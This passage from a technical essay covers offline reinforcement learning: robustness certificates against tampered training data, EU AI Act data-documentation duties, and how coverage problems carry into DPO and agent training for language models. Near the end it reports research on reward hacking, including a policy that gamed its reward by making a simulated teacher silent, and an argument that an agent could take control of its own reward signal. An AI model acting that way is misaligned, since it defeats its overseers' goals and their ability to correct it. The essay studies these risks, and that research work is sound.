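Adding or removing a trajectory affects only one part, so it changes at most one vote. Changing one vote can reduce the winner's lead by two, because the winner loses a vote and the runner-up may gain it. If the lead is greater than 2K, no K additions or removals can change the action. For example, if 50 policies vote 36 to 14, the lead is 22, so ten additions or removals cannot change the action. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, since the old and new versions may belong to different parts.

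The certificate guarantees only that a decision is stable, and the decision may be worse because each policy learns from much less data. Suppose we divide the two-step dataset into ten parts, and seven of them contain at least one A-L episode. If the policies consider only recorded actions, A wins by seven votes to three, and the decision can withstand one change. With 50 parts of two episodes each, at most ten parts contain an A-L episode, so B wins by at least 40 to 10. That decision can withstand 14 changes, even though B is the worse action.

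Wu and colleagues tested COPA on two Atari games, Freeway and Breakout, and on a highway driving simulator. Decisions in Freeway could withstand the most changes to the training data, and those in Breakout the fewest. Counting votes over several recent steps helped in Freeway, where the right action usually stays the same from one step to the next, but often made things worse in the other two.

They also calculate a lower limit on the total reward by following every sequence of actions that K changes could cause and taking the worst result. This requires an environment without randomness, so it can't be used for hospital patients. Neither guarantee holds if someone alters more than K trajectories or tampers with the training algorithm.

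Wu and colleagues designed COPA for deliberate tampering, but its certificates also help trace decisions. If a decision can withstand 14 changes, removing any 14 trajectories would leave it the same. Checking this by retraining without each possible set of 14 would take far too many training runs, whereas voting needs only 50. However, the result applies to the voting policy, not to one trained on the whole dataset. Dividing the data also makes it easier to delete a record, because the developer has to retrain only the policy that learned from the part containing it.

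### What must developers document?

The European Union's AI Act will require developers of "high-risk" systems to document their training data. High-risk systems include those for uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and some AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

Article 10 of the Act covers data quality. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 10* (2026) lists design choices, data collection, preparation and bias among the matters that developers must manage, and describes the required data as relevant, representative and free of errors. Nobody could promise error-free hospital records, but the law itself is less strict than the summary. The text in Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (2025) requires data to be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent" possible, free of errors.

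The European Commission's *Annex 4* requires the technical documentation to include, where relevant, datasheets that describe where the training data came from and how the developer obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned it.

Data cleaning can greatly affect an offline policy. In the wrong-reward experiments, removing only the records of falls ruined CQL's performance on the walker, and someone who received only the cleaned file could not have known why. A good datasheet for an offline policy would record any cleaning, why each trajectory ends, and how often each action appears in important situations.

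These duties do not apply yet. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use on those dates will be covered only if their design later changes significantly. However, developers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The amendment also moved machinery to a part of the Act where Article 10 does not apply directly, so the data rules for many industrial robots will depend on separate machinery law. Smaller companies may use a simplified documentation form.

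### Objections to relying on the data

Finding the cause of a decision does not justify the decision, even if the records behind it are sound. If a policy prefers a drug because ten patients did well on it, those patients may have been lucky or less ill than the others. But an auditor who finds that a treatment decision depends on a faulty record, such as the misleading blood pressure reading in the previous section, has good reason to reject the decision.

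Often no single record explains a decision, because the decision depends slightly on each of thousands of records. Estimates of each record's influence are also too inaccurate to identify the ones responsible. An auditor can instead remove a whole group, such as all the records from one doctor or one faulty monitor, and retrain the policy to see whether the decision changes. When influence is spread this thinly, a single false record can't do much harm, but a fault that all the records share, such as the missing season in the airline data, still can.

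Privacy concerns may prevent an auditor from seeing the records at all. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies robot models that turn images and instructions into actions. It warns that a full trajectory can reveal sensitive information about a user's behaviour, surroundings or work. *PrivORL* (2025) offers a partial solution by releasing artificial trajectories instead of real ones. It generates them under differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one record hardly changes the probability of any result.

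Artificial data may be enough to study common behaviour, but its privacy guarantee also hides the influence of individual records. In the maze, one walk in a hundred could determine what the policy does at the junction, and an artificial copy of the dataset might contain no similar walk. An auditor who needs to trace a decision therefore has to see the real records, perhaps under supervision at the hospital.

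The records may also no longer exist. The amended AI Act allows the AI Office, the EU's central AI regulator, to order a company to keep any data needed to check compliance. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the office's exclusive powers cover systems built on the same provider's general-purpose model and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. Most hospital policies would fall outside both categories, and an order can't recover logs that have already been deleted. A hospital can avoid the problem by requiring in its contract that the developer keep the exact training file for as long as the policy is in use.

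Even a complete dataset does not determine the policy. *RORL* (2022) compares algorithms trained on the same Hopper data from a half-trained agent, and their average scores range from 0.8 to 104.8, where 100 is expert level. One algorithm averaged 75 with a standard deviation of 31 over four random seeds. An auditor with only the dataset could not have predicted whether the robot would hop or fall over.

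Still, the data influences the policy whichever seed is used. Du and colleagues trained 30 policies on each dataset with different seeds, and their test could usually recognise which dataset a policy came from. The shadow policies used the same algorithm as the suspect policy, so the result may not hold when the algorithms differ. To reproduce a policy, an auditor needs the training code, settings, starting weights and seed as well as the data. Retraining with other seeds would then show whether a bad decision recurs or was an accident of one run.

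## Do the same problems arise in language models?

A language model is a policy. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next token, or the whole response if we treat that as one decision. Several stages of training use a fixed dataset. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers is behaviour cloning. Preference training often uses a fixed set of response pairs in which people have marked the better response. Developers also train agents (models that use tools over many steps) on stored transcripts of earlier runs.

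The usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is partly offline. Developers first train a reward model to score responses, using a fixed set of response pairs that people have compared. The language model then writes new responses and learns from their scores. If the reward model overrates a kind of response that nobody compared, the new responses don't correct the error, because no person judges them.

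### Preference training as offline learning

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed both the reward model and the fresh responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same goal as RLHF:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response, and π_ref is a reference model, usually the model before preference training. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own responses, so it measures how far the policy has moved. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. The derivation has four steps:

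1. For any reward, the best policy is π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1.
2. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x).
3. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The two responses share a prompt, so Z(x) cancels.
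4. The policy can therefore learn directly from the pairs. For a preferred response y₊ and a rejected one y₋, the loss is

−log σ(β · log(π(y₊ | x) / π_ref(y₊ | x)) − β · log(π(y₋ | x) / π_ref(y₋ | x)))

| Offline reinforcement learning | DPO |
|---|---|
| State | Prompt |
| Action | Whole response |
| Recorded reward | Which of two responses a person preferred |
| Behaviour policy | The model that wrote the responses |
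| Penalty for leaving the data | KL penalty, with strength β |
| Bootstrapping | None, because each prompt leads to one decision |

Without bootstrapping, a bad estimate cannot spread to earlier states, but responses missing from the data still cause trouble.

### A response that appears in no pair

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 45% each and C a probability of 10%. People compare A with B many times and prefer A in three quarters of cases, but nobody compares C with anything. With β = 1, the DPO loss is lowest when A is three times as likely as B. Many policies meet that condition:

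| A | B | C | DPO loss | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67.5% | 22.5% | 10% | 0.562 | 0.12 |
| 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.562 | 0.80 |
| 3% | 1% | 96% | 0.562 | 2.05 |

The loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, so a policy that rarely gives C can have the same loss as one that almost always does. The loss is derived from an objective that penalizes the policy for diverging from the reference model, but it compares the two only on responses in the dataset.

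RLHF measures the KL divergence on the policy's own responses, so it penalizes a policy that often gives C. How often the best policy gives C still depends on the reward model's estimate. The best policy gives C 5% of the time if the reward model scores C the same as B, but 53% of the time if it wrongly scores C 3 points above B.

In a neural network, the probability of C depends on how the network generalises from A and B, and it may generalise well. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses, each with two features, where the middle response is halfway between the other two. The preference data compares only the first response with the middle one. The reward function as printed makes the missing third response the worst, but swapping its two numbers gives the intended result, with rewards of 1 for the first response, 5.5 for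 the middle one and 10 for the missing one. With β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, DPO then raises the probability of the missing response from 33% to 99% and lowers that of the middle one from 33% to 1%, although the middle one wins 99% of its comparisons.

This explains how DPO can improve a model while making both the preferred and the rejected responses less likely, an effect that several groups had noticed. But the preference pairs would be the same if the missing response were terrible. Song and colleagues simulated 500 responses with no shared features and compared only half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the other half, although the data contained no information about their quality.

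### Coverage, fresh samples and stronger penalties

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs the data to cover every possible policy, a demanding condition that older offline guarantees also required. RLHF needs coverage only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, provided that the reward model's scores are bounded. They then added a KL penalty to DPO, calculated on newly generated, unlabelled responses. With this penalty, a 2.8-billion-parameter model summarising Reddit posts won 50.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, against 44.4% with plain DPO, and its KL divergence fell from 69 to 49. It still did worse than published results for online RLHF, so uncontrolled drift from the reference model is probably only part of the problem.

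Training a model on its own current responses can help even without new human judgements. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline training using the same loss. The offline version learned from a fixed set of human comparisons. The online version learned from its own current responses, ranked by a preference model trained on those same comparisons. On four datasets, online training generally gave better responses at the same KL divergence and reached higher peak performance, although the researchers had tuned only the offline version extensively. The gap between the two remained when they used larger models.

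Tang and colleagues found that neither the variety nor the quality of the offline data convincingly explained the gap. Offline policies were better at telling which of two responses people would prefer, but worse at writing good ones. Using offline data that resembled the starting policy's own responses did help. This fits the coverage ratio better than it fits a general measure of variety. Their models were not the strongest of the time, so the size of the gap may be different for current models.

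Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, attribute the problem to the KL penalty itself. KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref, so making a rare response a thousand times as likely adds little to the penalty. They add a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the ratio itself. In the DPO loss, this means replacing log(π/π_ref) with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref) and limiting extreme values.

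We can see the difference by putting numbers into one of their examples. A reference model gives an acceptable response (reward 0.5) 50% of the time and a useless one (reward 0) 49% of the time. It gives an excellent response (reward 1) and a terrible one (reward 0) 0.5% of the time each. A dataset of 100 pairs has a 13% chance of containing neither rare response, and the learner may then guess wrongly which of them is excellent. If it does, and β = 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty gives the terrible response 60% of the time. Its true average reward is 0.20, lower than the reference model's 0.26. With the combined penalty, the best policy gives the terrible response 3% of the time, and its true average reward is 0.47.

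Huang and colleagues prove that their pessimistic method does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. They also prove that if preferences can be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A, covering one good policy is not enough for any algorithm to guarantee good performance. They tested the method on Reddit summaries with a one-billion-parameter model. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred its summaries to a baseline's.

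| β | Passes through the data | DPO | Combined penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

With the usual settings (first row), the difference is within the margin of error. The stronger penalty mainly helps when developers train for too long or set β too low.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses DPO that collects new pairs from the current policy after every update. Unlike a fixed dataset, these pairs can improve during training. If each batch is large enough, the updated policy produces pairs that cover the target better, which makes the next update more accurate.

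However, new pairs are useful only if their labels are reliable. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on the judgements of a weaker language model. Offline training did consistently better than online training. According to the paper, this was because the stronger model's new responses moved away from the kind of text that the weak judge had learned to assess. Updating the judge as the policy changes might fix this, but someone would have to supply reliable judgements for it to learn from.

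### Agents trained on stored transcripts

Each tool call changes what an agent sees next, so the problem has many steps again. A coding agent that runs an unusual command may get an error message that doesn't appear in any training transcript. Collecting new experience is also expensive because developers have to build and run environments for the agent to work in.

*OffSeeker* (2026) trains an agent for long research tasks by applying DPO to whole trajectories. A fine-tuned model attempts each task several times, and an evaluation scores the attempts. Pairing the two best attempts with the two worst gives four pairs per task, and the method keeps only those with a real difference in score, about 21,000 in total. DPO starts from the same model that made the attempts, so the data resemble that model's own behaviour, a property Tang and colleagues found helpful. But a preference between whole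 trajectories doesn't show which step made the difference. If a successful attempt includes a pointless search, DPO treats that search as part of the better attempt.

*AgentBrew* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead assigns credit to individual actions. Its agent explores an application once and keeps every trajectory, good or bad. Training then gives more weight to informative actions and suppresses ineffective ones, without a program that checks whether each task succeeded. Like the weighted cloning in implicit Q-learning, this can use the good parts of failed attempts, which would be lost if those attempts were filtered out. The failures also provide evidence about which actions turn out badly.

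Copying transcripts can also make a model forget abilities it already had. To avoid this, *SAPD* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits each trajectory into separate decisions. At each decision, the model reads the recorded history and writes its own response. Training uses these responses, along with estimates of how much better or worse each step was than the alternatives. The responses are never run in an environment.

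This makes the actions new, but the states stay fixed. In the second state of the two-step example, the model could propose R, but it would not receive the reward of −1. The training signal would have to come from a source that already identified R as bad. Errors could also still compound, as they can in behaviour cloning.

### When the reference model is itself an imitation

A penalty for diverging from the reference model is meant to keep behaviour acceptable and reward estimates accurate. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that it may not keep behaviour acceptable, because the reference model is only an imitation of the people whose behaviour developers trust.

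The two-step example shows the basic problem. The behaviour policy never takes R, but suppose a clone of it takes R 1% of the time in the second state. A policy that always takes R has an infinite KL divergence from the behaviour policy, but only log 100, or 4.6, from the clone. With β = 0.1 and the false value of 1.5 for R, the best policy under the KL penalty takes R 99% of the time. Huang and colleagues' combined penalty reduces this to 8%, still more than the behaviour policy's zero.

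The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an ideal imitator that predicts human behaviour using every computable explanation of it, with more weight on shorter programs. For any program that predicts the demonstrators well, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until some new event and then acts to maximise reward. Past data cannot rule out the longer program, because the event has never happened. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the imitator must assign the switch a probability of roughly one in a million. A policy that makes the switch then has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 20 bits, or 14 in the natural units used above, however long it goes on acting. More training data helps very slowly, since simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

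The argument matters for safety only if near-maximum reward is harmful, for example because the agent could get it by taking control of its own reward signal, and the agent is capable enough to find such a strategy. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the main limitation of their negative results is that no real language model is an ideal imitator.

They therefore tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. The policy wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, Mixtral wrote the student's, and the reward was higher when the student's replies sounded more positive. The total KL divergence over a 256-token conversation was limited to 10 for some policies and 20 for others. The policies learned to make the teacher say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reliable reward of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came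 from the first few silences, and staying silent after that added very little. GPT-3.5 chose the original model's conversations over those of the limit-10 policies 85% of the time, and over those of the limit-20 policies 89% of the time.

A limit of 10 allows roughly the behaviour that Mixtral would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly ignores a student in even one of 22,000 real conversations, so the policy was probably further from the human data than from Mixtral. The experiment shows that a policy can exploit simple behaviour that an imitator fails to rule out, but not that the highest-reward behaviour is usually simple, which the theorem also needs. The harm was also minor, since the teacher was only rude.

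One proposed solution is an imitator that keeps several plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one model gives R a 1% chance and another gives it none, the imitator never chooses R. It chooses L 99% of the time and asks a person for help the other 1%. If the true demonstrator is among the models, a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the demonstrator. Requests for help become rare over time, but nobody has found a practical way to build such an imitator for language models.

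In a discussion on the LessWrong forum, also titled *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another argued that rewards can apply more widely than examples of behaviour, because a person can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria without being able to produce the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues accept that staying close to human behaviour may limit a very capable system. This limit is a reason to want something better than imitation, but it doesn't make an imperfect reward safe to maximise.

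### Where the comparison breaks down

Responses are much longer than most actions in offline reinforcement learning, so small changes to each token's probability add up. In the summarisation tests by Song and colleagues, the smaller DPO model had a KL divergence of 45 from its reference, for summaries of at most 53 tokens. This means a typical summary was about 3 × 10¹⁹ times as likely under the new model as under the old one. No preference dataset is large enough to make worst-case coverage bounds useful at such ratios. If DPO still works, it must be because the network generalises between similar responses. A KL limit of 10 or 20 looks strict compared with 45, but it still allowed Mixtral's silent teacher.

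Developers also know the reference model's probabilities exactly, whereas a hospital can only estimate how its doctors choose treatments. Developers can therefore compute how much a new model has changed the probability of any response, including one that appears in no pair. This change does not always show how well the data cover that response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the pairs often come from an older model or a different one. When the model that produced the pairs is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training a reference model to imitate the preferred responses.

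The most useful difference for an overseer is that a language model can write thousands of responses without anyone acting on them. An auditor can therefore look for a response like C by sampling from the new model and reading the responses whose probability has risen most. Judging these responses may be harder, because a person who can see that a teacher is silent may not notice a subtle error in a long medical answer, and an automatic judge may make the same mistakes as the reward model. For agents, even sampling becomes difficult when the consequences of an action appear only in a working environment.

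The preference file also contains much less of what shaped the policy than a robot's dataset does. Whether a model generalises from A and B to C depends largely on the text it learned from before preference training. An auditor with every preference pair could find that C is missing, but would need to run the model to find out how often it now gives C.
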